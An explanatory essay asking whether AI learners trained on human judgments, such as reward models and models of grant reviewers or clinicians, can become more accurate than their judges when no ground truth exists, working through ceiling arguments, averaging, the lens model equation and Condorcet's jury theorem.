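# Can a learner trained on human judgment do better than its judges where there is no ground truth?

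## What it means to learn from judges and to do better than them

Many AI systems learn from human judgment. Developers train chatbots on answers that people wrote and on people's choices between answers. Social-media companies train filters on moderators' decisions about which posts break the rules, and makers of medical software train image classifiers on radiologists' readings of scans. Such a system usually works faster and more cheaply than the people it learned from. It is less obvious whether it can also be more accurate, especially where nobody has the correct answers to check against.

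A *judge* is a person, or a model standing in for one, whose answers, choices or ratings serve as training data. The *learner* is the system that trains on them. The *target* is what the judges are supposed to assess, such as the true diagnosis behind a scan or the real merit of a research proposal. *Ground truth* is a record of the target that does not depend on the judgments under test. A biopsy result can be ground truth for a radiologist's reading of a scan, unlike another radiologist's opinion of the same scan. The *ceiling argument* is that a learner trained only on judgments cannot be more accurate than the judges, since all its information about the target came through them.

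### How a learner learns from people

In *imitation learning*, people supply finished answers and the learner learns to reproduce them. A language model does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and the product of these probabilities along a text is the probability of the whole text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the training texts more probable. Developers train the model first on a very large amount of ordinary writing, then on a smaller set of questions and good answers. This second stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as imitation of the ideal responses that people wrote. A classifier fitted to radiologists' labels imitates in the same sense, with a label in place of a text. Success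 is measured by how closely the model matches what the person wrote, so training on a false answer pushes the model towards the falsehood.

In *preference learning*, people compare answers instead of writing them. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to chatbots. One model, asked for the name of the South African president, answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the rater preferred that answer. From many such choices developers fit a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score, $r$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

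$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

An answer has a 50% chance of being chosen if the two scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The reward model then scores the language model's answers in place of the raters, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

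A preference is weak evidence about the target. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. The fitted scores also have no natural zero, since adding ten points to every answer's score leaves every predicted choice unchanged. The reward model therefore only ranks answers, and a highly ranked answer can still be poor.

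Lambert sets apart a newer kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Game-playing programs that improve by playing against themselves have the same advantage. The economist Tom Cunningham notes in his blog post *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) that such a program gets direct feedback on whether it has won. These learners have a source of information besides the judges, so the ceiling argument does not apply to them.

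### Three situations without ground truth

People say "there is no ground truth" about situations that have little in common.

Sometimes the target exists but nobody observes it. An old photograph, for example, may or may not show a dog. There was a fact about what stood in front of the camera, but nobody recorded it, and we have only people's judgments of what they see. Cunningham notes that most tests of image recognition treat people's labels as the correct answers, even though people sometimes see a dog where there was none. A learner would lose marks on such a test for being right where the labellers were wrong. This can be easy to fix by photographing real dogs, or blurring clear photographs of dogs, and then testing both people and the learner on pictures whose contents somebody knows.

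A forecast differs from the photograph because the record will come later. Predictions of where Venus will be on 16 June (again Cunningham's example) can't be checked until that day. Predictions of how a school reform will affect children's adult earnings can't be checked for decades, and in the meantime a learner trained on them has only the predictions.

For other questions there may be no fact beyond what people judge. A sentence means roughly what speakers take it to mean, so Cunningham writes that human performance on reading comprehension tests "effectively is the ground truth". Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different chatbots, and asks which is better. Unlike the question of who the president is, this may not be a question of fact. Perhaps one poem really is better and readers can be mistaken about it, or perhaps "better" means only that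 readers like it more, or would like it more on reflection. People dispute which account is right, but they sometimes set a standard without settling the dispute. Cunningham reports that companies that moderate content typically define the correct decision as either the majority vote of paid raters or the considered judgment of a senior employee. The choice matters because the majority of raters can be wrong only under the second definition.

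The claim that a learner is more accurate than its judges has a clear meaning for the dog and for Venus, whether or not anyone can check it. For the poems, the claim can't be true or false until someone defines accuracy.

### Four senses of "better than the judges"

Even when a correct answer exists, a learner can be better than a group of people in several senses, because a group has stronger and weaker members and can also pool its answers. Cunningham distinguishes four. Let $a(q)$ be the correct answer to question $q$, $\bar a(q)$ the learner's answer, and $\hat a_i(q)$ the answer of judge $i$, out of $m$ judges. All four senses use the mean squared error, which is the average over questions (written $E$) of the squared difference between an answer and the correct one. The learner's error is $E[(a(q)-\bar a(q))^2]$, and in each sense it must be no larger than the quantity in the last column.

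| Sense | The learner must match or beat | Error to match or beat |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | the average judge | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} E[(a(q)-\hat a_i(q))^2]$ |
| Medium | the judges' averaged answer | $E[(a(q)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\hat a_i(q))^2]$ |
| Strong | the best single judge | $\min_i E[(a(q)-\hat a_i(q))^2]$ |
| Super-strong | the best judge on each question | $E[\min_i (a(q)-\hat a_i(q))^2]$ |

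(Cunningham's post has $1/n$ where the number of judges is $m$, and its last formula takes the minimum before squaring, which would pick out the most negative error. The table follows his verbal descriptions.)

An example with known answers shows how the four can differ. Three people guess the weights of three parcels, and so does a learner trained on guesses like theirs. A scale gives the true weights as 10, 20 and 30 kg.

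| | Parcel of 10 kg | Parcel of 20 kg | Parcel of 30 kg | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 11 | 22 | 28 | 3 |
| Ben | 15 | 20 | 36 | 20.3 |
| Cai | 10 | 27 | 35 | 24.7 |
| Averaged answer | 12 | 23 | 33 | 7.3 |
| Nearest guess on each parcel | 10 (Cai) | 20 (Ben) | 28 (Ana) | 1.3 |
| Learner | 12 | 22 | 32 | 4 |

The three people's errors average 16 and the learner's error is 4, so the learner is better in the weak sense. It is also better in the medium sense, because the average of the three answers has an error of 7.3. It fails the strong test because Ana's error is 3, and it fails the super-strong test by a wider margin. The claim that the learner outperforms people at guessing weights can therefore be true even though someone who knows Ana would do better to ask her.

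The result also depends on which questions go into the average. If the average covers only the heaviest parcel, the learner is off by 2 kg, the same as Ana, and passes all four tests because a tie counts as a pass. Cunningham deliberately leaves open whether the average covers all questions or a subset.

Despite their names, the tests don't run in a single order from weakest to strongest. Passing the super-strong test implies passing the strong one, which implies passing the weak one. Passing the medium test also implies passing the weak one, because the error of the pooled answer is never larger than the judges' average error. But, as Cunningham notes, the medium and strong tests have no fixed order. In the parcel example, Ana beats the averaged answer, so a learner could pass the medium test without passing the strong one. The reverse can happen if two people miss every weight by 6 kg,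 one always too high and the other always too low. Their averaged answer is perfect. A learner that misses every weight by 1 kg is closer than either person on every parcel, so it passes the super-strong test but fails the medium one.

The super-strong standard is odd because nobody can tell which guess is nearest on each parcel without already knowing the weights. The standard is sensible if the nearest guesser is a specialist whom we could have picked out beforehand. But if a hundred people are guessing more or less at random, one of them will land close to the truth by luck, and every extra guesser makes the standard harder to meet without adding anyone who knows more.

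Every formula in the table contains $a(q)$, so nobody can calculate either side of the inequality without a record of it. For the dog in the photograph, the inequality is still true or false without that record. Some of the tests change when judgment itself defines the correct answer. If the correct answer is the average of the judges' answers, the medium standard is zero error, and a learner can at best tie it. The learner can still beat the average judge, because individual judges' answers differ from that average.

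### Reviewers scoring grant proposals

Research funders ask experts to score proposals and award money largely based on those scores. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports that the Spanish funder La Caixa already uses language models to pick out the proposals that look weakest. Two experts then look at these briefly, and if both agree that a proposal is weak, it gets no full review.

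Sandström and Thelwall had a range of language models score 142 fellowship applications from 1994 to the Swedish Medical Research Council. The models' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the experts' average scores. The highest correlation was 0.33, a little over half the correlation between two reviewers. These correlations measure agreement, so a model that detected merit the reviewers had missed would have had a lower correlation with their scores. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a review tool for grantmakers, reasonably treats expert ratings as "operational reference points", since there is no record of merit to use instead.

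The merit of a proposal has a foot in all three situations. Nobody finds out what most rejected projects would have achieved. Funded projects produce results some years later. And part of what reviewers call merit may consist in what their field happens to value. To make the arithmetic possible, suppose that each proposal has a true merit on a scale from 0 to 100 and that nobody sees it. A reviewer's score is then

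$$\text{score} = \text{true merit} + \text{shared error} + \text{individual error}$$

The *shared error* is the error that all of a proposal's reviewers have in common, perhaps because its topic is in fashion. The *individual error* is one reviewer's own error, which is independent of the other reviewers' individual errors. If a proposal deserves 70, the shared error is +5, and two reviewers have individual errors of −15 and +10, their scores are 60 and 85.

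Suppose both errors average zero across proposals, the shared error has a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 5 points, and each reviewer's individual error has a standard deviation of 15. If the two errors vary independently, the squares of their standard deviations add, so a single reviewer's mean squared error is 5² + 15² = 250, and a typical miss is the square root of that, about 15.8 points. All the reviewers are equally accurate, so the average reviewer and the best single reviewer set the same standard, 250. The standard set by the averaged score depends on how many reviewers it includes.

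The 15 points are realistic. In *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings had a standard deviation of 15.6 points, and those from two reviewers of the same proposal correlated at only 0.259. About 74% of the variance was therefore between reviewers of the same proposal, a standard deviation of about 13 points. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) found that single-reviewer reliability, the equivalent of the 0.259 correlation, was similar at four Norwegian funders, between 0.18 and 0.29. They caution that some disagreement reflects legitimate differences over debatable proposals, in which case part of the variation is not error.

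There is no comparable check for the 5 points of shared error. The Austrian figures leave a standard deviation of about 8 points between proposals, which combines real differences in merit with errors the reviewers share. If all the reviewers overrate a fashionable topic, their scores agree, and the overrating appears in the statistics as a difference in quality. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 5 points and is unrelated to merit, merit has a standard deviation of about 6. Other splits fit the ratings equally well.

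## The argument that the judges set a ceiling

A model trained on grant reviews sees the proposals and the reviewers' scores, never the merit behind them. It does well in training when it predicts the scores, so it is hard to see how it could learn which proposals the reviewers got wrong. The ceiling argument generalises this worry:

1. All the learner's information about the target reaches it through the judgments.
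2. Training rewards the learner for agreeing with the judgments and for nothing else.
3. A perfect learner therefore reproduces the judgments, errors included.
4. So the learner's work can be no better than the judges' own.

A "perfect" learner here has unlimited data and computing power and agrees with the judgments as closely as possible. Real learners fall short of this, so if the argument is sound, a larger model won't do better than its judges.

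Cunningham describes a simple case in which the conclusion holds. One person observes the answers to some questions, forms beliefs about the others, and writes down every observation. A computer with the same prior assumptions trains on what the person wrote and arrives at the same beliefs, so it answers every question as the person would, including the ones the person gets wrong. If the person writes down only some of the observations, the computer generally does worse. But this case has only one judge, who never gives two different answers to the same question, and the computer starts from that judge's assumptions.

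### Silver and Sutton on prejudgement

Silver and Sutton (2025) defend a version of the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. They object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", as when an expert rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it. Relying on such ratings, they write, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", because the assistant can't discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. Suppose the best advice for a patient is something the expert wrongly thinks useless. If the assistant happens to suggest it, the expert will give it a low rating, and training will make the assistant less likely to suggest it again.

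Silver and Sutton have a similar worry about copying how people reason. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their ideas. An agent that doesn't test its ideas against the world becomes, they write, "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

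Silver and Sutton propose using what they call grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. A language tutor could learn from its students' exam results, for example. People can supply grounded rewards too. Silver and Sutton expect an assistant to learn more from people who eat a cake and report whether it was tasty than from an expert's opinion of the recipe. So they object to human feedback only when it comes before the consequences. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. According to the news site The Decoder, Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge.

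The ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe is high. No single person has all of "existing human knowledge", so a learner could be better than every individual judge and still be below the ceiling.

### A learner that copies a mixture of experts

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that one kind of learner can't beat the best of its judges. They imagine $k$ experts. Asked question $x$, expert $i$ gives answer $y$ with probability $f_i(y|x)$. An expert picked at random, with equal chances for all, answers each question in the training data, so the answers follow the mixture

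$$\bar f(y|x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y|x)$$

Each answer also has a reward, which represents how good it is, but the learner never sees it. $R(f)$ is the average reward, over the test questions, of answering according to $f$. Like a language model, the learner trains by making the answers in its data as probable as possible. With unlimited data and no restriction on what it can represent, it does this best by matching $\bar f$.

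When such a learner answers a question, the result is the same as picking one of the experts at random and letting that expert answer. Its average reward is therefore the average of the experts' rewards:

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i)\le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The equality holds because expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the answers, and the inequality holds because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. This is the paper's Proposition 1 and its full proof. If three doctors are right about 60%, 70% and 80% of cases, the learner is right about 70%. That matches the average doctor, which is enough for the weak sense of "better than the judges", but it fails the strong test because one doctor is right more often.

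The proof covers only a learner that answers at random in the proportions it has learned. Zhang and colleagues also show that a learner can beat all its experts if it instead gives the most probable answer, which amounts to taking a majority vote. By doing this, a chess model they trained outplayed everyone in its training data.

The proof also assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question, which is unrealistic, since lawyers write more about law than doctors do. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions in their own field correctly and 50% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 70%. If the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal answers in the training data and the doctor wrote 80% of the medical ones, a learner that picks between their answers at random in those proportions is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%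 of the time, which is better than either expert.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give a condition that must hold if such a learner is to beat two experts, $a$ and $b$:

$$E\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big]>0$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is expert $a$'s average reward on question $x$, and $g(a|x)$ is the share of the answers to $x$ that come from $a$. The condition requires each expert to tend to write more on the questions where that expert is the better of the two. It is necessary but not sufficient, and it can fail. Cunningham points out that the people who talk most about conspiracy theories seem to be among the least accurate, and a learner that copies what people write on such subjects may do worse than the average person.

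### An error floor from lost information

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, aims for a much more general result, the "Human-Bounded Intelligence" theorem. An input $X$ has a true answer $Y^*$, and a judge supplies a signal $S$, such as a label or a rating. Let $R^*(f)$ be the error of a model $f$ measured against the true answers and $R_H(f)$ its error measured against the judges' signals. The theorem has three main assumptions:

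- All the information about $Y^*$ available in training comes through $S$.
- As the data grow, training brings $R_H$ down to its lowest possible value.
- The models with the lowest $R_H$ are not the models with the lowest $R^*$. Even the best of them is worse than the best possible model by a gap $\gamma_H$ greater than zero:

$$\gamma_H=\inf_{f\in\arg\min R_H}\big(R^*(f)-R^*_{\text{opt}}\big)>0$$

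The theorem is that, however much data the learner gets, its error ends up at least $\gamma_H$ above the lowest possible error. Leaving aside some technical conditions, this follows from the second and third assumptions. By the second, the learner approaches a model with the lowest $R_H$, and by the third, every such model has an error at least $\gamma_H$ above the lowest possible.

The third assumption therefore already contains the conclusion. The theorem assumes that a learner in perfect agreement with its judges must still be wrong, and anyone who doubts that judges set a ceiling doubts this too. The proof does not use the first assumption, the one about information.

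Rodriguez Dominguez attributes the gap to lost information and claims it is positive whenever the judges' signals don't fully reveal the target. This doesn't follow. Suppose individual reviewers' errors are typically 15 points, so that one score is a poor guide to a proposal's merit. If those errors average zero for every proposal and the reviewers share no error, the average score equals the true merit. The average is also the prediction with the smallest squared error, so a sufficiently flexible learner with unlimited data would find it, and $\gamma_H$ would be zero.

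The paper's own illustrative formula leads to the same result:

$$S=Y^*+\varepsilon_H+b_H(X)+\big(q_H(Y^*)-Y^*\big)$$

$\varepsilon_H$ is random noise with an average of zero, $b_H$ is a systematic preference, and $q_H$ is a loss of detail, as when judges must give different answers the same label. A learner that minimises squared error predicts the average of $S$ for each input, so the noise averages out and the other two terms remain. Rodriguez Dominguez counts noise as one of the floor's three components, but noise only slows learning and doesn't contribute to the floor when data is unlimited.

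Even a systematic preference may do no harm, so another theorem in the paper is false as stated. According to that theorem, preference learning must end in worse behaviour whenever the judges' bias differs from one way of behaving to another. But suppose two possible answers are worth 10 and 5, and the judges value them at 11 and 5. The bias differs between the answers, but the judges still prefer the better one, so a learner trained to please them gives it.

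### What the data-processing inequality rules out

Rodriguez Dominguez also gives an argument from information theory, and this one does use the first assumption. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If the learner's parameters $\Theta$ depend on the true answer only through the judges' signals, then

$$I(Y^*;\Theta)\le I(Y^*;S)$$

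No processing of the signals can add information about the answer (the data-processing inequality). Reaching a given accuracy takes a minimum number of bits, so if the signals carry too few, some error must remain.

The inequality is correct, but the limit it sets depends on how many judgments $S$ includes. Take a yes-or-no question with even odds and judges who are right 75% of the time. Settling the question takes one bit, and a single judgment carries about 0.19 bits. A hundred judgments with independent errors together carry nearly the whole bit. The learner can't have more information about the answer than all the judgments together contain, but that may be far more than any one judge has. More judgments are useless only if they would look the same whichever answer were true.

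Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives an error floor without assuming one. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely targets, and the learner must identify the right one from a feedback signal that carries at most $C$ bits. Cao's bound then becomes

$$\text{error rate}\ge 1-\frac{C+1}{\log_2 M}$$

With 16 possible targets and a two-bit signal, the learner is wrong at least 25% of the time, and feedback about other targets doesn't lower this bound. But the learner in this model gets only one signal about each target, and the proof assumes that the context gives no clue to which target is correct. A second, independent two-bit signal about the same target could raise the total to four bits, which would lower the bound to zero. Grant proposals usually get more than one review, and their text presumably contains clues to their merit.

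Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, think the inequality is also misleading because it ignores the limits of computation. The rules of chess already settle which moves win, so in the strict sense AlphaZero added almost no information to them by playing against itself. It still became far better at chess than people who know the rules. Similarly, a learner might work out consequences of people's judgments that nobody had the time or ability to work out. This makes improvement possible, though not necessarily likely in any particular case. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, but they caution that it doesn't show whether the structure is relevant to a given task.

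Rodriguez Dominguez's experiments don't do much to establish a floor. The main ones trained three small reward models on 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers and tested them on 300 pairs, with three random seeds. Models trained on human choices alone predicted the human choice 39.9%, 43.3% and 44.1% of the time. Adding a score from another language model raised this to 45.8%, 44.0% and 46.5%, still below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The test also treats the human choice as the correct answer, so it can't detect a gap between people's choices and the truth. In further runs with 2,000 to 16,000 training pairs, human choices alone did slightly better than the combination for all three models at 8,000 pairs.

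Another experiment used GSM8K, a set of math word problems with known answers. The reward model picked the correct solution from a pair 69.6% of the time. Adding the answer key as an outside signal raised this to as much as 100%.

### The ceiling for a model trained on grant reviews

The grant reviewers described earlier typically have a shared error of 5 points and individual errors of 15, so one reviewer typically misses by about 15.8. If a learner trains on an unlimited number of their scores to minimise squared error, it predicts the average score that such reviewers would give each proposal. Its training data doesn't include the true merit of any proposal, but individual errors cancel in the average, which leaves the true merit plus the shared error. The learner's mean squared error is therefore 5² = 25, and its typical miss is 5 points, which makes it about three times as accurate as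 any reviewer it learned from.

Proposition 1 still holds here. A learner that drew a score at random from the distribution it had learned would reproduce the individual judges' error and miss by 15.8 points, as they do.

A panel of human reviewers can average its scores too. With $n$ reviewers, a typical miss is $\sqrt{25+225/n}$ points, which is 11.7 for two reviewers and 6.9 for ten. The typical miss never falls below 5 points, however large the panel is.

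Squared error makes the learner look a little better than it is. If merit has a standard deviation of about 6 points, as the Austrian ratings would allow, a model that gave every proposal the average score would miss by only 6 points and be useless for choosing between them. But the ideal learner is also better at ranking, since its scores have a correlation of about 0.77 with true merit, compared with 0.35 for a single reviewer's.

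A real learner also makes mistakes in predicting the average score. If those mistakes are typically 10 points and unrelated to the shared error, the learner misses true merit by about 11.2 points, which is still better than one reviewer. The language models that Sandström and Thelwall tested agreed only weakly with the experts' average scores, so they were far from predicting those averages perfectly.

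The error that reviewers share sets the ceiling in this example, and we can't work out that error from a single reviewer's accuracy. If the two numbers were swapped, so that the shared error was 15 points and the individual error 5, a reviewer would still miss by 15.8 points, but the ideal learner would miss by 15, which is hardly an improvement. Silver and Sutton's ancient thinkers are in this second position, because if everyone explains the weather by spirits, averaging their explanations doesn't remove the spirits.

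The main replies to the ceiling argument either reject part of it or change the situation it describes. Averaging refutes step 3, because a perfect learner need not reproduce errors that vary from judge to judge. Step 4 is doubtful because people can recognise good work that they couldn't produce, so a learner trained on their ratings may produce better work than theirs. Premise 1 is false if the learner has already learned something about the target from other training. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) mentions this as a possible reason why strong models sometimes outperform the weaker supervisors that trained them. Premise 1 is also false if the learner trains on later outcomes, one of the sources of reward beyond human judgment that *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys. Helping the judges doesn't contradict either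 premise, but it raises the ceiling by making their judgments more accurate.

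## Random errors, which averaging removes

Even a single judge makes errors that a learner need not copy. People who judge the same case twice often give different answers because they were tired or distracted on one occasion, and such differences carry no information about the case. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether removing such errors would make a judge more accurate. One example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates, from telephone interviews, how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. If the estimates had a correlation of about 0.40 with what the callers later did, could anyone raise that correlation without knowing what any of the callers did?

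### A statistical model of one judge

*Judgmental bootstrapping* replaces a judge with a statistical model of that judge's past judgments. The judge sees the same kinds of numbers about every case, which psychologists call *cues*, and gives each case a rating. A linear regression finds the cue weights that best predict these ratings. To rate a new case, the model multiplies each cue by its weight and adds up the results. This is a very simple form of imitation learning, and it uses no information about the true answers.

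The model always gives the same rating to the same cues, which people don't. But if the psychologist rightly treats a certain combination of cues as more alarming than the cues taken singly would suggest, a weighted sum can't express that. The model is more accurate than the judge if the gain from consistency is larger than the loss from ignoring such combinations.

Goldberg compared them using data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists each rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. They based their ratings on the patients' profiles from a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, and the models used the 11 scores in each profile. Every patient had been diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, with roughly half in each group. The diagnoses were also human judgments, but they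 didn't depend on the 29 psychologists' ratings, so they could serve as ground truth. Goldberg measured *validity*, the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses. He also created a "composite judge" by averaging the 29 ratings of each profile.

| | Validity |
|---|---|
| Least accurate judge | 0.14 |
| Typical judge (mean of the 29) | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a judge | 0.31 |
| Model of the composite judge | 0.33 |
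| Composite judge | 0.35 |
| Most accurate judge | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a judge | 0.43 |
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The typical model was slightly more valid than the typical judge, and 25 of the 29 models were more valid than the judge they imitated. When Goldberg fitted each model to half of the profiles and tested it on the other half, the model still did better than its judge in 86% of comparisons. When he fitted it to only a tenth of the profiles, it did better in 72%. The task should have suited the clinicians, who believed that a diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores, which a weighted sum cannot capture.

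### When the model is more accurate than the judge

The comparison can be worked out exactly. Let $Y_s$ be the judge's ratings and $Y_e$ the true values, both rescaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Regress each of them on the cues:

$$Y_s=\hat Y_s+\varepsilon_s,\qquad Y_e=\hat Y_e+\varepsilon_e$$

$\hat Y_s$ is the model of the judge, $\hat Y_e$ is the best linear prediction of the truth, and the two $\varepsilon$ terms are what the regressions leave unexplained. Least-squares regression makes these leftovers uncorrelated with every cue, and so with both predictions. The judge's validity, $r_a$, is therefore the sum of two covariances:

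$$r_a=\text{cov}(\hat Y_s,\hat Y_e)+\text{cov}(\varepsilon_s,\varepsilon_e)$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Let $G$ be the correlation between the two predictions and $C$ the correlation between the two leftovers. The predictions have standard deviations $R_s$ and $R_e$, which measure how well the cues predict the judge and the truth. Since the total variance is one, the leftovers have standard deviations $\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$ and $\sqrt{1-R_e^2}$. This gives the *lens model equation*:

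$$r_a=G\,R_e\,R_s+C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The model's own validity, $r_m$, is the covariance of $\hat Y_s$ with the truth divided by the standard deviation of $\hat Y_s$, or $G R_e R_s/R_s=G R_e$. Subtracting one validity from the other gives the model's advantage:

$$r_m-r_a=G\,R_e(1-R_s)-C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The first term is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from a fixed linear rule, and the second is the accuracy the judge gains from whatever valid knowledge those departures contain. The model is more accurate if the loss is larger than the gain. If a linear formula predicts the truth perfectly, $R_e$ is 1, the gain is zero, and an inconsistent judge with any validity does worse than the model.

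For the typical psychologist, Goldberg found $G$ = 0.68, $R_e$ = 0.46, $R_s$ = 0.77 and $C$ = 0.08. Inconsistency lowered the psychologist's accuracy by 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.072, while knowledge that the linear model missed raised it by only 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046. The model's net advantage, 0.026, is close to the 0.028 that Goldberg reports from the unrounded data.

The composite judge, by contrast, is more accurate than its model. Here $G$ = 0.72, $R_s$ = 0.89 and $C$ = 0.13, so the accuracy lost by departing from a linear rule falls to 0.036 and the accuracy gained rises to 0.052. Averaging 29 ratings has already removed most of the random variation, so the model has little left to remove. The departures that remain are also more informative than a single clinician's, and the model discards them.

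Averaging across clinicians also reduces consistent errors that a model of one clinician would keep. A clinician who always gives too much weight to one score makes such an error, and a model of that clinician makes it even more consistently. When 29 clinicians have different habits of this kind, their errors partly offset one another, which is presumably why $G$ rose from 0.68 to 0.72. Like mistakes made on a bad day, these are individual errors because other judges don't share them, but removing them takes several judges. This helps to explain why the composite judge was more valid than the typical model.

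The composite judge was less valid than the best clinician, so it fails the strong test of beating every judge. But nobody could have identified that clinician without the diagnoses. Goldberg found that consistency was unrelated to accuracy. Agreement with the composite was not a reliable guide to accuracy either, because the models of the clinicians who differed most from it were either much better or much worse than it was.

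### How large the gain usually is

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 78 papers covering 259 tasks. The average validity was 0.64 for the models and 0.55 for the judges. The models' advantage was larger where the truth was more predictable and the judges less consistent, and smaller where the judges had more expertise. These averages probably overstate the models' advantage, because many of the experimental papers gave no value for $C$ and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. That assumption removes the only term in the equation that can favour the judge. They suggest it as a reason the models' advantage was larger in laboratory studies than in field studies.

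In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) analysed 52 tasks from 35 studies, leaving out studies in which the judges received feedback or could learn during the task. The models' validity was on average 0.07 higher than the judges' (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13), and the models did better on 42 of the 52 tasks. The average gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, where the interval included zero.

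The gain also varied with the kind of answer that counted as correct. It averaged 0.08 on 33 tasks with an objective outcome, such as a bankruptcy or the next day's temperature, and 0.07 on 15 tasks with a test score. It averaged 0.03 on four tasks where the correct answer was itself a judgment, such as one physician's rating of how severe a patient's heart failure was. Four tasks are too few to support a conclusion, and the interval ran from −0.19 to 0.25.

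The lens model equation gives a reason to expect a smaller gain on such tasks. The physician's rating contains random error of its own, which makes it harder to predict. This lowers $R_e$ and so shrinks the first term of the model's advantage. If the physician and the judge also share habits that a linear model misses, $C$ rises and favours the judge, whether or not those habits are sound.

### Whether the model distils the judge's expertise

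Goldberg's explanation was that the judge has a sound policy and applies it unreliably, and that the regression recovers the policy without the unreliability. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, pointed out that this requires a further comparison. If the weights contain the judge's expertise, they should predict better than weights drawn out of a hat. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, therefore drew random weights for the cues in five datasets, 10,000 sets for each, fixing only the sign so that every cue counted in the sensible direction. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The validities were:

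| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that a formula assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

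Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights overall, and equal weights did better on every task. This is because a weighted sum of cues changes little when the weights change, as long as each weight has the right sign. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and have the same variance, $X+2Y$ and $2X+Y$ have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which cues matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them.

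This undermines the idea that the regression finds a hidden policy worth preserving. In all five datasets, the models were still more valid than the judges whose ratings they imitated, so it doesn't support the ceiling argument. But some of the improvement apparently came from the model builder's own assumption that cues simply add up.

How the modeller enters the cues can also matter. Dawes describes a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and linear models of the officers classified 72% correctly. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios that had very lopsided distributions and reanalysed the data. In that analysis, 72% of the models did better than the officers they imitated.

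### Majority votes

With more than one judge, a simple way to remove individual errors is to count votes. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. Suppose a question has two possible answers and one of them is correct. Condorcet's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, has two premises:

- Every judge has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
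- Whether one judge is right is independent of whether the others are.

The probability that the majority is right then grows as the (odd) number of judges grows, and it approaches 100%.

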